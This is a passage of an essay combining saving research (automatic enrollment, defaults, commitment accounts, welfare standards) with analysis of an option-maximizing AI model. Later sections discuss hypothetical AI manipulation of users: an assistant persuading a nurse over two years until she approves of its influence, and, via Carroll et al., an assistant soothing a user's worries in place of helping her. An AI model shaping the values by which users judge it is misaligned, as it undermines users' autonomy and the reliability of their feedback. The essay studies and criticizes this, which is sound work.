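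Earning one or two extra would be sensible for someone unsure of her appetite, but a second experiment makes that explanation less likely. People earned jokes, which then appeared on a screen for three minutes in total, so earning too many left no time to enjoy each one. The ideal number was about 6.6. People earned 11.3 on average, but those who first thought about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier.

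The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* describes a third experiment, in which some people learned after earning 12 chocolates that they could earn no more. They could have kept making the noise without earning more chocolate, but they worked less than people without a limit and rated themselves happier. An assistant using the original measure of empowerment would have opposed this limit, just as it would oppose a locked savings account.

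"We're not claiming our result directly applies to real life," Hsee told Chicago Booth Review (*Why You're Working Too Hard*, 2013), and he hoped other researchers would run field studies. A worker's extra earnings can pay for her retirement or go to her children, whereas leftover chocolates were worthless by design. The experiments show that people can keep earning from habit even when they have no use for more, but not how much of anyone's lifetime saving comes from that habit.

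### How many people wait too long

In *Measuring Self Control Problems*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues asked 1,520 Americans in 2003 to imagine winning ten free dinners at any restaurant, to be used within two years. People said how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they expected to use. About 70 percent gave the same number for both, 11 percent expected to use more than their ideal, and 19 percent expected to use fewer. Most of the gaps were small, and only about 10 percent expected to fall short by two dinners or more.

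Among the 374 households with full financial records, those who expected to use too few dinners had about 25 percent more wealth than similar people with no gap, or about $125,000 at the sample's median wealth of about $500,000. This is the best evidence here that people who tend to postpone small pleasures save more over a lifetime. But it is only a correlation, and a demanding job could produce both the wealth and the unused dinners. Most of the people who expected to use too few gave answers that did not fit the usual account of temptation, and Ameriks and colleagues suggest that they may have just been busy.

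Rick, Cryder and Loewenstein (2008), in *Tightwads and Spendthrifts*, asked 13,327 people how their usual spending compared with what they would like it to be. They classed 24 percent as tightwads, who spend less than they would like because paying feels painful, and 15 percent as spendthrifts, who spend more than they would like. The other 60 percent spent about as much as they would like. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.83 between tests up to six months apart and 0.72 between tests about a year or more apart.

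The proportions depended heavily on who answered:

| Group | Spend or enjoy less than they would like | Spend or enjoy more than they would like |
|---|---|---|
| Ameriks and colleagues: members of a pension provider | 19% | 11% |
| Rick and colleagues: *Globe and Mail* readers | 36% | 6% |
| Rick and colleagues: *New York Times* readers | 25% | 15% |
| Rick and colleagues: mostly students in Pittsburgh | 21% | 18% |
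| Rick and colleagues: viewers of a Philadelphia news program | 19% | 29% |

Most of these people were better educated than average, and over a third of the pension provider's members had doctorates. Many of the newspaper readers had followed a link from an article about the pain of paying, which may have attracted people who feel it. The Philadelphia viewers had the least education of the groups for which Rick and colleagues report it, and they were the only group with more spendthrifts than tightwads. But there were only 193 of them, and about three-quarters were women, who were less likely than men to be tightwads. The counts of tightwads and spendthrifts also depend on the cutoffs, which the researchers set by simply dividing the range of possible scores into three roughly equal parts.

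A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a quarter of people regularly enjoy less than they would like, with the general population probably in the lower half of that range. This is about as large as the group of households, fewer than 20 percent, that Scholz and colleagues found short of their savings targets. (Many retirees also spend little of their wealth, though fear of medical bills and the wish to leave an inheritance may explain part of that.)

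An assistant could not tell from bank statements whether people spend little because spending pains them, as it does tightwads, or because they enjoy saving. Only the tightwads would be better off spending more. In the survey by Rick and colleagues, the pain people felt when spending was almost unrelated to the pleasure they took in saving. Rick and colleagues also found that tightwads were less happy than people who felt no conflict about spending, according to Kiplinger.

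### Saving too little and enjoying too little at once

People who enjoy too little because they are reluctant to spend don't necessarily have much saved. In the survey by Rick and colleagues, 24 percent of tightwads had less than $10,000 in savings, and this group made up about 6 percent of everyone who answered the savings question. Of the tightwads who used credit cards, 20 percent carried debt from month to month. Some of the tightwads with low savings were probably young or had a pension they did not count as savings, so not all of them were undersaving.

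Kivetz and Simonson think some people overspend on necessities, which are easy to justify, and they point out that one person can need more restraint in some things and more indulgence in others. Present bias can make someone both save too little and put off enjoyment when each begins with a chore. A naive woman with β = 1/2 may put off joining her employer's pension plan and also put off arranging a holiday she has wanted for years. Meanwhile, she spends her pay on things that need no planning, such as takeaway meals, a slightly better phone contract and things for the house.

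General pressure not to spend might raise her savings, but it would also give her another reason not to go on holiday. She would be better off using one afternoon to set up a monthly transfer to savings and book the trip.

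## What steering people toward saving and study has achieved

Many employers already set up monthly transfers into savings for their workers. Banks have offered accounts that limit withdrawals, and universities have sent students messages urging them to study. These programs are the closest evidence of how much people change when pressed to save or study, though none of them accompanies a person all day, as an AI assistant could.

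### Early success with automatic enrollment

Workers have traditionally had to sign up for their employer's retirement plan. Under automatic enrollment, the employer signs them up, and they have to act only if they want to leave or change the amount they save. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that made this change to its 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) summarize the results in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, an overview of 25 years of research. Among workers who had been in the job for 3 to 15 months, automatic enrollment raised participation from 37 to 86 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled workers had changed neither the amount they saved nor how the plan invested it.

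Procrastination explains part of this. In a 2001 survey that the overview describes, 68 percent of one employer's workers thought they were saving too little and 24 percent planned to save more soon, but only 3 percent did so. Another employer required new workers to choose a savings rate by a deadline, then later dropped the requirement. The deadline did not favor saving over spending, but participation in the third month was 28 percentage points higher with it than without it. Workers without a deadline took two and a half years to reach the same level.

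Defaults can also lower saving. When one company raised its default from 3 to 6 percent of pay, the share of workers saving exactly 6 percent rose from 24 to 49 percent. Most of that increase came from workers who would otherwise have saved less, but the share saving more than 6 percent fell from 41 to 30 percent. Madrian and Shea, quoted by Econlib, warned that in their simulations automatic enrollment could leave workers with less in total after only a few years, because so many stayed at a low default.

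The Save More Tomorrow plan was meant to raise saving by having workers commit part of their future pay raises. In the first company to try it, an investment consultant suggested a higher savings rate to each worker and offered the plan to those who declined. Thaler and Benartzi reported in *Save More Tomorrow* that 78 percent of the people offered the plan joined and that 80 percent of those were still in it at the fourth raise. Participants' average savings rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months. Workers who had accepted the consultant's first suggestion ended up at 8.8 percent, and those who refused both offers at 5.9 percent.

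These differences are large, but the workers chose which of the three groups to join, and those who agreed to save more the next year may have done so anyway. Thaler and Benartzi (2013) nevertheless argued for making such increases automatic, since about three-quarters of automatic enrollment plans started workers at a saving rate of just 3 percent and many workers stayed at that rate for years. They estimated that automatic increases had added $7.4 billion to US retirement savings in 2013, assuming that each person who accepted the increases saved an additional 3 percent of income because of them.

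### What remains after people change jobs

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tested assumptions of this kind in *Smaller than We Thought?*. Several of them had done the early research on automatic enrollment. They studied nine US companies that had introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases (escalation), or both, but only for workers hired after a certain date. This let them compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

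Their measure of saving accounts for later withdrawals. For each worker, they calculated the retirement savings she had on leaving the job, after any withdrawals, assuming a constant return of 5 percent a year. They then found the constant savings rate that would have produced the same balance. If a worker contributes 6 percent of her pay for two years, gets no employer contributions and withdraws half the money when she leaves, her rate by this measure is 3 percent. The average across workers shows what a policy would do over a career if people behave the same way in each later job and every employer has the same plan.

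The table shows how the estimated effect shrank as the researchers replaced assumptions with data on what workers did. Each figure is the increase in the savings rate, in percentage points of income, adjusted for age, sex, pay and length of employment.

| What the estimate takes into account | Enrollment alone (4 companies) | Escalation added to enrollment (2 companies) | Both at once (3 companies) |
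|---|---|---|---|
| First year only, assuming 85% accept escalation | – | 1.82 | 3.50 |
| First year only, with actual acceptance | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Behavior over five years | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

For a worker who earns $50,000, automatic enrollment would appear from the first year to add $1,100 a year to her retirement savings. The full estimate is $310. (For escalation, an earlier version of the paper gave 0.3 points, the figure in the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*.)

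Workers who had to sign up for themselves raised their savings rates faster than workers whose employers had enrolled them, so they partly caught up. People were also less passive than economists had thought. At the companies that used only automatic enrollment, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their savings rate at least twice since their fourth month.

Escalation lost much of its effect because people declined it. The 85 percent acceptance figure came mostly from data that ended before the first increase was due. In a wider set of 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that 43 percent of workers went through with the first increase, 36 percent with the second and 29 percent with the third. Most of those who accepted would probably have raised their savings at a similar pace anyway. Acceptance is higher, at 60 to 63 percent, in plans run by the investment company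 Vanguard. The estimated effect of escalation rises to 0.87 points with Vanguard's rates and the generous assumption that none of the additional increases would have happened otherwise.

Withdrawals reduced the effect of automatic enrollment the most. On average, workers cashed out 42 percent of their balance when they left a job. This was not always their choice, because employers could close any account with less than $1,000 and send the owner a check. Automatic enrollment creates many of these small accounts because it brings in people who leave within months. At one company with a default contribution rate of 2 percent, it raised participation by 72 percentage points in the fourth month. But about four-fifths of the workers left within five years, and the long-run gain in saving was only 0.17 percent of income.

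The averages come from few companies, and the enrollment effect ranged from 0.08 to 1.37 points, but an earlier estimate by a partly overlapping team is similar. *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2018) put the gain at 4 to 5 percent of first-year pay eight years after hiring, or a little over half a percent for each year. A gain of 0.62 points is still 19 percent of what the average worker at the companies behind the averages was saving without automatic enrollment.

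The model of the naive household described earlier predicts this pattern, because the present bias that keeps the household from signing up also leads it to spend the money once a job change lets it make a withdrawal.

### Where the extra saving comes from

A worker can fund her pension contributions by spending less, saving less elsewhere or borrowing, and her retirement account looks the same in each case.

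The US Army began automatically enrolling new civilian employees in a retirement savings plan at 3 percent of pay. In *Borrowing to Save?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022) found that four years after hiring, this had raised total contributions by 4.1 percent of a year's pay, with little change in borrowing, no significant change in credit scores and little sign of financial distress. But their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizable rise in debt.

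A larger natural experiment in the UK did find that automatic enrollment increased debt. The government required all employers to automatically enroll their workers in a pension, and it assigned starting dates to companies with fewer than 30 employees effectively at random, using the last two digits of a tax reference number. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, linked the pension and credit records of about 650,000 workers at these companies. Each month of enrollment added £32 to £38 to the average worker's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, mainly personal loans and overdrafts. Debt therefore offset about a fifth of the new pension saving.

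Workers themselves paid only £13 to £15 of the monthly amount, and employers and tax relief covered the rest. The extra borrowing was about half of what workers gave up in pay. Borrowing can still make sense, since each £1 of lost pay put about £2.50 into the pension, but the advantage shrinks if the debt stays unpaid. An overdraft cost 19.7 percent a year at the time, while the main pension fund returned about 5.7 percent. By the eighth year, a worker who borrowed £1 at that rate and never repaid it would owe more than the £2.50 in her pension had grown to.

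Enrollment increased debt without increasing financial distress. After 41 months, it had lowered the share of workers with a recent loan default by 1.6 percentage points and raised the share with a mortgage by 1.9 points. Some workers may have borrowed to move into a new home. Others may have borrowed because the employer's contribution made them richer, or because they never cut their spending to match their smaller paychecks. The data can't separate these explanations.

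Choukhmane and Palmer (2025), in *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, used records from a large UK bank to observe what people spent, which neither of the two studies above did. They studied the next stage of the same policy, when the government raised the minimum total contribution from 2 percent of salary to 5 percent in April 2018 and 8 percent in April 2019. They compared the affected workers with workers who were already contributing more than the new minimum.

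For every £1 the change took out of people's pay, they cut their spending by £0.34 and covered the rest by running down their bank balances and borrowing more. Nineteen months after the first increase, the average affected worker had £1,247 more in her pension and had lost £816 in pay. She also had about £150 less in her bank account, £100 more on her credit card and £150 more in other non-mortgage loans.

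Customers mostly cut spending on restaurants, leisure and shopping, and hardly changed what they spent on housing and utilities. The third with the least money in the bank cut their spending sharply, while the third with the most showed no significant change because they could move existing savings into the pension. The increase therefore reduced enjoyment most for the people with the least savings, though whether it left them better off depends on the standard used. An assistant that counted the bundles of goods a person could afford would probably repeat this pattern.

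Choi and colleagues cite research by Choukhmane in which workers whose employer had automatically enrolled them were less likely to save at their next job if they had to sign up there. Automatic enrollment apparently did not teach them a habit of saving.

### A default of 12 percent

Most of these defaults were between 1 and 6 percent of pay, but one company headquartered in the UK started new workers at 12 percent. Beshears, Guo and colleagues, in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023), followed 671 people the company hired in 2006 and 2007.

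The company's rules made 12 percent a poor contribution rate for almost anyone. The company added nothing to the first 12 percent of pay a worker contributed, but matched the next 6 percent in full. Suppose a worker wanted to contribute an average of 12 percent of her pay over two years. If she contributed 12 percent each year, she would have 24 percent of a year's pay, before investment returns. If she contributed 6 percent the first year and 18 percent the second, she would give up the same amount of pay but have 30 percent.

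Most people left the default quickly. Only 35 percent were still there after three months and 25 percent after a year. In earlier studies of 3 percent defaults, between 33 and 71 percent had stayed for roughly that long. About three-quarters of those who left chose a lower rate. The most common choice, made by 31 percent of the whole group, was 4 percent, the official minimum for staying in the plan. Another 10 percent raised their rate to 18 percent and received the full match. Two-thirds of the same workers never changed the plan's default investments. They seem to have known roughly how much they wanted to save, even if they had no view on how to invest it.

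The people who stayed at the 12 percent default earned about a third less than their savings rate would have predicted. Among people who changed their rate, lower earners moved further from 12 percent than higher earners did, mostly downward, which suggests that the low earners who stayed didn't do so because the rate suited them. Beshears and colleagues think low earners faced larger obstacles to making a decision, such as procrastination or unfamiliarity with finance. If so, some of the people who kept the default were among those it suited least.

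This evidence comes from one company and has no comparison group of workers who had to sign up for themselves. In two other experiments that the paper reviews, a much higher default also had a limited effect. In a laboratory, raising the default from 3 to 15 percent raised the average hypothetical choice from 7.3 to 9.2 percent. When a website for self-employed Italian psychologists raised its pre-filled rate from 10 to 20 percent, the average contribution rose from 10.2 to 11.7 percent.

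The UK's national increase to 8 percent did not lead noticeably more people to opt out, but refusing the higher rate would have cost them money. Workers could not stay in the plan and contribute less, and anyone who left gave up an employer contribution worth 3 percent of salary.

### Accounts that limit a person's own withdrawals

Unlike a default set by an employer, a commitment account is chosen by the saver. In a trial published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so the restriction was its only special feature. About 28 percent opened one. After a year, average bank savings had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the comparison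 group. The average for the group offered the account includes the many people who turned it down.

Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were especially likely to open the account, as the theory of commitment predicts. The trial is good evidence that some people want their savings locked and save more when they are.

A later trial by Anett John in the Philippines went worse. Clients promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 percent of the clients who signed up broke their plan and paid the penalty. John suggests that many had chosen penalties too small to overcome their present bias.

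The woman with β = 1/2, who must give up 10 units this month to gain 15 next month, could easily make this mistake. Suppose she expects her β to be 0.6. She predicts that saving will be worth −10 + 9 = −1 to her on the day, so a penalty of 1.5 units looks sufficient. But when the day comes, saving is worth −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, so she pays the penalty instead and ends up with neither the savings nor the 1.5 units. The people most at risk are those who know they are biased but underestimate how much. If she had predicted her β correctly, she would have chosen a penalty above 2.5 or refused the account, and if she had thought she was unbiased, she would have seen no need for a penalty.

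An assistant could improve on the bank here. If it had watched her break several plans, it might estimate her β better than she could and warn her that the penalty was too small. It could do this for any plan she wanted to keep, including one to take a holiday.

### Messages that urge students to work

Attempts to get people to study have had less success than attempts to get them to save. Philip Oreopoulos and Uros Petronijevic reported in 2019 on five years of experiments with nearly 25,000 students at three campuses. The programs included online exercises and coaching by text message. Some of the coaching slightly increased the time students spent studying, but none of the programs significantly improved grades, even among students at greater risk of dropping out.

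These students studied about five to eight hours a week less than they planned to, and the programs did not close that gap. Coaching convinced some of them that good grades would take more work than they had thought, but they lowered the grades they expected instead of working harder.

Reaching more people doesn't by itself make a campaign effective. Kelli Bird, Benjamin Castleman and colleagues tested two campaigns that encouraged more than 800,000 students to apply for financial aid for college. The campaigns copied features of smaller programs that had worked, but they did not raise the number of students who received aid or enrolled.

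Narrower requests have worked better. Damon Clark, David Gill and colleagues ran experiments with about 4,000 college students. Those who set a goal for how many practice exams they would complete did more of them than students who set no goal, and their course results may have improved a little. Setting a goal for the final grade had no clear effect.

Published results also tend to overstate how well nudges work in general. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos that compared nudges carried out by government teams with those in academic journals, excluding changes to defaults. The government teams' nudges had smaller effects, and selective publication accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the difference.

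A default works for saving because the employer can move the money without the worker doing anything, but a student has to do the reading herself to learn from it. An assistant could fill in the bookkeeper's course application, but it would then have to persuade her to study on many evenings, and persuasion has a poor record. An assistant that also taught her the material might do better than a text message, since the interruption would come with some help.

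### What a persistent assistant would change

An assistant could do more than these programs do. When a worker changed jobs, it could enroll her in the new company's plan the same day, at the savings rate she had already reached. It could move her old balance into another retirement account before her former employer mailed a check. Each time she declined an increase, it could raise the subject again, as often as every day. UK employers must re-enroll workers who have opted out, but only every three years.

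At the nine companies, withdrawals alone reduced the estimated effect of automatic enrollment from 1.48 to 0.62 percent of income. This suggests an assistant could more than double the long-run effect by preventing all withdrawals, without raising anyone's contribution rate.

Beshears and colleagues point out in their overview that some of that money would be better left within reach, since a person between jobs may badly need cash. Being able to opt out also protects people. At the company with the 12 percent default, most workers for whom the rate was wrong corrected it within three months by changing a number on a form. If an assistant had responded to each attempt with a new argument against changing the rate, more of them would probably have stayed at 12 percent, and the low earners who already found the decision hard might have given up first.

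Much of the leakage happens without a decision, however. A former employer may close a worker's $800 account and send her the money without her asking, or she may forget to join her new plan. An assistant could fix both problems by doing the paperwork and asking her once. This would help people with present bias while leaving anyone who needs the cash free to take it. Repeated pressure would be necessary only for people who had understood the choice and still said no.

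An assistant that could see all of a person's accounts would also prevent borrowing. Pension plans take money from someone's pay whether or not she has an overdraft, while an assistant could tell her to pay off the overdraft first. An assistant that counts options would favor that advice, because expensive debt reduces what she can afford later. It would not count moving money from a savings account to a pension as a gain, because the transfer adds nothing to her total wealth.

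UK workers cut their spending by only 34 pence for each £1 of pay they lost, because they also borrowed and drew on existing savings. If an assistant held them to the same pension contribution and blocked every other source of money, they would have to cut spending by the full £1, about three times as much. Judging by what they cut before, much of that would come from meals out and leisure.

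## By whose standard saving more is an improvement

Whether an assistant helps people by making them save more depends on how one judges what is good for people whose plans and actions conflict. Suppose a nurse earns $4,000 a month. Every January she plans to save 10 percent of her pay, or $400 a month, but every payday she saves only 3 percent, or $120. Economists have proposed several standards for deciding whether she would be better off saving $400, and they lead to different answers.

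### Siding with the January plan

The long-run criterion sets β to 1, so it favors the plan. The main argument for it is that she gives any month extra weight only during that month.

Even so, the criterion supports saving 10 percent only if β explains the whole gap. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of what she spends plus one-ninth of the logarithm of what she saves, so she plans to save 10 percent. For present bias alone to reduce that to 3 percent, her β would have to be about 0.28, which is lower than most estimates. If her β is 0.75, present bias would reduce her saving only to 7.7 percent, so something else must explain the rest, such as bills she forgot about in January. If those bills come every month, the long-run criterion supports saving only about 4 percent.

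A deeper objection is that the β–δ formula describes her choices without identifying which of them is the mistake. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two ways to read such a reversal. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it at a distance from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people think about a reward too abstractly to appreciate it properly until it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that her choices alone can't settle which one was the mistake.

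Asking her which choice should count doesn't settle the question either, because she has to answer in advance. If she opens an account in January that she can't touch until December, she has again shown what she wants in January. People's interest in commitment devices is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that their plans express what they really want.

Evidence that one of the choices rests on a misunderstanding would help. In the case of addiction, for example, Bernheim and Rangel would disregard choices a user makes when something associated with the drug is present, because after repeated use, such things disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards. Economists have little evidence of this kind about ordinary spending.

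The nurse might still be making a detectable mistake. Perhaps she spends the extra $280 each payday because she expects to make up for it next month, as she has expected for two years. An assistant could show her that record on payday. If she then saved the $400, her earlier spending would look like a mistake, but if she spent the money anyway, her payday choice would still conflict with her January plan. That plan needs the same check, since she may choose 10 percent only by forgetting that her car breaks down every year.

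Bernheim has since suggested that the long-run criterion may appeal to some economists because they are successful workaholics imposing their own values on other people. This suggestion about their motives doesn't show that the criterion is wrong. People's regrets don't settle the question either, because many wish they had saved more and many wish they had enjoyed themselves more.

### Never overruling a choice

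Bernheim and Rangel propose a more cautious standard. Option x is better for a person than option y, written xP\*y, only if she never chooses y when x is available. They show that any standard that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a person's choice.

The nurse chooses $400 over $120 in January and $120 over $400 on payday, so by this rule neither is better. Bernheim and Rangel would accept that ambiguity instead of favoring either choice.

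The rule can still rank the two amounts if one of them comes with a large enough bonus. Suppose that in January she would agree to save only $120 for a bonus of more than $60, and that on payday she would save $400 for a bonus of more than $90. Saving $400 with a $100 bonus is then better than saving $120 without one, because she would choose it on both dates. Saving $120 with a $70 bonus is better than saving $400 without one for the same reason. With a bonus below $90 for saving $400, or below $60 for saving $120, her choices still conflict.

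An assistant that followed this rule could move her savings from a fund that charges 1 percent a year to an otherwise identical one that charges 0.1 percent, since she would presumably want that in any month. But it would have no grounds for pressing her to save the extra $280.

### Asking the nurse herself

Sunstein and Thaler want interventions to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein compares a good nudge to a GPS, which helps drivers get where they already want to go. This standard works well for someone who has one goal and keeps making mistakes in pursuing it. If the nurse wants to save 10 percent and has never found the form for changing her contribution, an assistant that fills it in makes her better off by her own judgment, whenever she is asked.

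The standard is much less helpful if she wants different things at different times, such as when she approves of a $400 transfer in January but objects to it on payday. Sunstein's later wording, which refers to choices free from behavioral biases, favors the transfer only by assuming that her payday choice is the biased one.

Sunstein observes that people make choices about whether to make choices, and that some would rather not decide at all. If the nurse finds the monthly decision tiresome and asks an assistant to take it over, complying is another way to respect her judgment. But she might well hand it over in January and want it back on payday. If she leaves a standing arrangement alone even on payday, that is better evidence that she wants it than a single enthusiastic request.

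### Doubting that there is an inner saver

The economists Robert Sugden, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman reject an assumption behind much of this search for the nurse's real preference. They deny that she has consistent underlying preferences about saving that her biases distort and a well-designed policy could recover. In one version of the antipaternalist view, as Sunstein summarizes it, people may have complicated preferences that outsiders misread as mistakes, so someone who keeps eating brownies may simply like them.

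Research on how people form preferences gives this view some support. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people's preferences changed with how researchers asked about them. People were more willing to accept a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers were equivalent. Their preferences also depended on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

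The nurse's two numbers could have similarly accidental origins. She may have taken 10 percent from a magazine article and 3 percent from her pension plan's default. In that case, moving her from one to the other would not restore anything.

This argument is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for her ideal savings rate. It is a weaker reason to leave her alone, because she complains about her own saving every January and might like some help. Many antipaternalists would offer "boosts", which improve people's general ability to make decisions. An assistant could teach her how savings grow by showing that $280 a month at 5 percent a year becomes about $233,000 in thirty years, and then leave the decision to her. Sunstein notes that many people struggle to distinguish boosts from informative nudges.

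### Where an empowerment objective fits

An option-maximizing assistant would not follow any of these standards. The difference is easiest to see by comparing the nurse with a colleague who also plans to save 10 percent but saves 15 because spending makes him anxious.

| Standard | The nurse (plans 10%, saves 3%) | Her colleague (plans 10%, saves 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion, if β explains the gap | Save more | Save less |
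| Bernheim and Rangel | No ranking | No ranking |
| As judged by themselves | Depends on when one asks her | Depends on when one asks him |
| Sugden; Rizzo and Whitman | No true rate to restore | No true rate to restore |
| Counting future options | Save more | Save still more |

The assistant's advice matches the nurse's plan only because it would push anyone to save more. Her 10 percent target is not part of its count of the bundles she could afford. If her mother fell ill and she lowered her planned saving to 2 percent to pay for care, the long-run criterion would change to 2 percent as well, but the assistant would count the care as a loss of options unless it gave her others in return.

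The behavior-based measures don't single out 10 percent either, because they give no special weight to the goals she actually has.

Sugden has proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people have consistent preferences. Like the assistant's standard, this treats opportunity as valuable whatever it is used for, but on Sugden's approach the nurse loses nothing by using an opportunity. If she can save or spend as she likes and chooses to spend, the arrangement has served her well, whereas an assistant that counts what she has left would treat the same purchase as a setback.

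### When the assistant changes the person who judges

Applying any of these standards requires consulting the nurse's choices or opinions, and an assistant that talks to her every day can change both. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modeled on the human brain, sees this as a problem for the whole idea of AI that empowers people. He argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nothing fixes exactly what a person's goals are and that other people can manipulate those goals, so it is very hard to state a principled difference between good counsel and manipulation.

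Byrnes thinks people usually distinguish counsel from manipulation by asking whose free will an action ultimately came from. If someone tricks Ahmed into pressing a button, the act seems to belong to the trickster. But every wish has earlier causes, so Byrnes doubts that this intuition can guide an AI that understands those causes well. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't, which lets a persuader think well of almost any influence they exert.

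More exact definitions also have problems. One would penalize an AI for moving a person's values away from what they would have been if it had done nothing. This would penalize an assistant for telling the nurse a fact, such as what her pension will pay, if it changed what she wanted. Another proposal is for the AI to inform people without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes finds this attractive, but thinks an AI can't explain a difficult idea well unless it cares whether the listener understands it, and what people believe affects what they want.

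Suppose the assistant spends two years talking the nurse into greater patience. It praises her when her balance rises and asks, before each purchase, whether she will remember it in ten years. By the end she plans to save 25 percent, does so every payday, and says she is glad. Her behavior now matches her plan, so there is no gap left to correct under the long-run criterion. She chooses 25 percent over 10 on every date, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks 25 percent higher if her old choices no longer count. She is also better off as judged by herself. Sugden, Rizzo and Whitman can't object that the assistant has suppressed an inner self that wants to spend, because they reject the idea of such a self.

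Her approval is poor evidence that the assistant treated her well, because the assistant produced that approval. Byrnes thinks people should judge such influence in advance, because someone who has been brainwashed would by definition be happy about it in hindsight.

Cannell replied that an AI devoted to human empowerment could face situations where manipulating people is the best way to increase their long-term potential. He added that any method of aligning AI with human interests has to deal with this problem. He is right that the problem is general, but an assistant that maximizes options also has its own reason to prefer a more patient user.

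### Choosing which version of her to satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) mathematically models an AI whose actions can change the values a person uses to rate it. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. An assistant optimizing only for her eventual satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her to eat well.

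Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to score an assistant when a person's values can change. The nurse shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose it takes the assistant six months to convert her. Her original values rate the thriftier life 5 points a month worse than being left alone, and her new values rate it 5 points a month better. Over two years:

- If her feelings at the time count, the assistant loses 30 points in the first six months and gains 90 in the next eighteen, for a total of +60.
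- If her original values count throughout, the total is −120.
- If her final values count throughout, the total is +120.

An assistant that scored itself by her feelings at the time would leave her alone if it planned less than a year ahead, and would change her if it planned further. Scoring itself by her final values would give it the most freedom to change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles scoring by final values, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

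Her original values can trap her, though they seem like a safer standard. If she has a child next year and sensibly decides to save 2 percent for a while, an assistant that follows the values she held last January would keep pressing her to save 10 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also show that following someone's original values doesn't always prevent unwelcome change. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

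Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only when it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, except that it requires agreement between a person's possible selves rather than between her choices. Under this rule, the assistant could not convert the nurse, because her original values rate the result at −120. The rule also has a similar drawback. When a person's possible selves disagree enough, the assistant must do nothing, and Carroll and colleagues concede that this would often happen. Some people want an AI, such as a tutor or a therapy chatbot, because it will change them.

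Kanwal and Tran consider that proposal too conservative. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within certain limits on how it changes her. One limit concerns inner coherence. At each date t, the AI would measure the disagreement D between a person's layers of preference, such as her immediate wants and her long-term commitments, and keep the total below a set tolerance ε:

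Σ γᵗDₜ ≤ ε

Here γ reduces the weight of conflict further in the future. Another limit, called reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when she looks back with her final values.

Neither limit does much to protect the nurse. Her wants and her plan differ today, and the assistant could make them match by raising both to 25 percent or by persuading her to be content with 3. She would later approve of either result, because the assistant would have shaped the values she judged it by. The protection would have to come from a further limit in the proposal on how far an AI may shift someone's preferences at all, which somebody would have to set.

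The problem grows if many people use such assistants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends Carroll and colleagues' analysis from one user to whole populations, whose values also drift between generations. If most of the nurse's friends also had assistants that favored saving, saving 25 percent might come to seem normal, and fewer people would suggest to her that it was a lot.

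### What teachers and parents can justify

Teachers and parents also change what people want, and often make them more patient. A child who hates practicing the piano may be grateful at 30 that her father insisted, and few people would call that brainwashing. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that education should shape desire back to Aristotle, and note that public health campaigns try to change people's wish to smoke. Cannell makes the same comparison with parents.

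The comparison shows that changing someone's patience isn't wrong in itself, and that her later gratitude can count for something. It does less to defend an assistant that maximizes options. A child has few settled plans for her father to override, whereas the nurse is an adult who has chosen to save 10 percent. A good father also cares about more than his daughter's options, so he will probably let her stop practicing if it makes her miserable. An assistant that counts only options would have no such reason to relent.

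Consent makes the comparison stronger. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that manipulation becomes therapy or coaching when people agree to it in advance. Another replied that quite a few people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them. People who agree to a process are predicting where it will lead, and they can be wrong.

A third commenter suggested asking whether a person would now defer to the opinion she will hold later. A chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's next move but would gladly copy it. But many people refuse to try heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the judgment they would then have. The nurse might well defer to the opinion she would hold after a course on pensions, but she would have much less reason to defer to the one she would hold after two years of daily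 persuasion by a program that scores itself on her unspent money.

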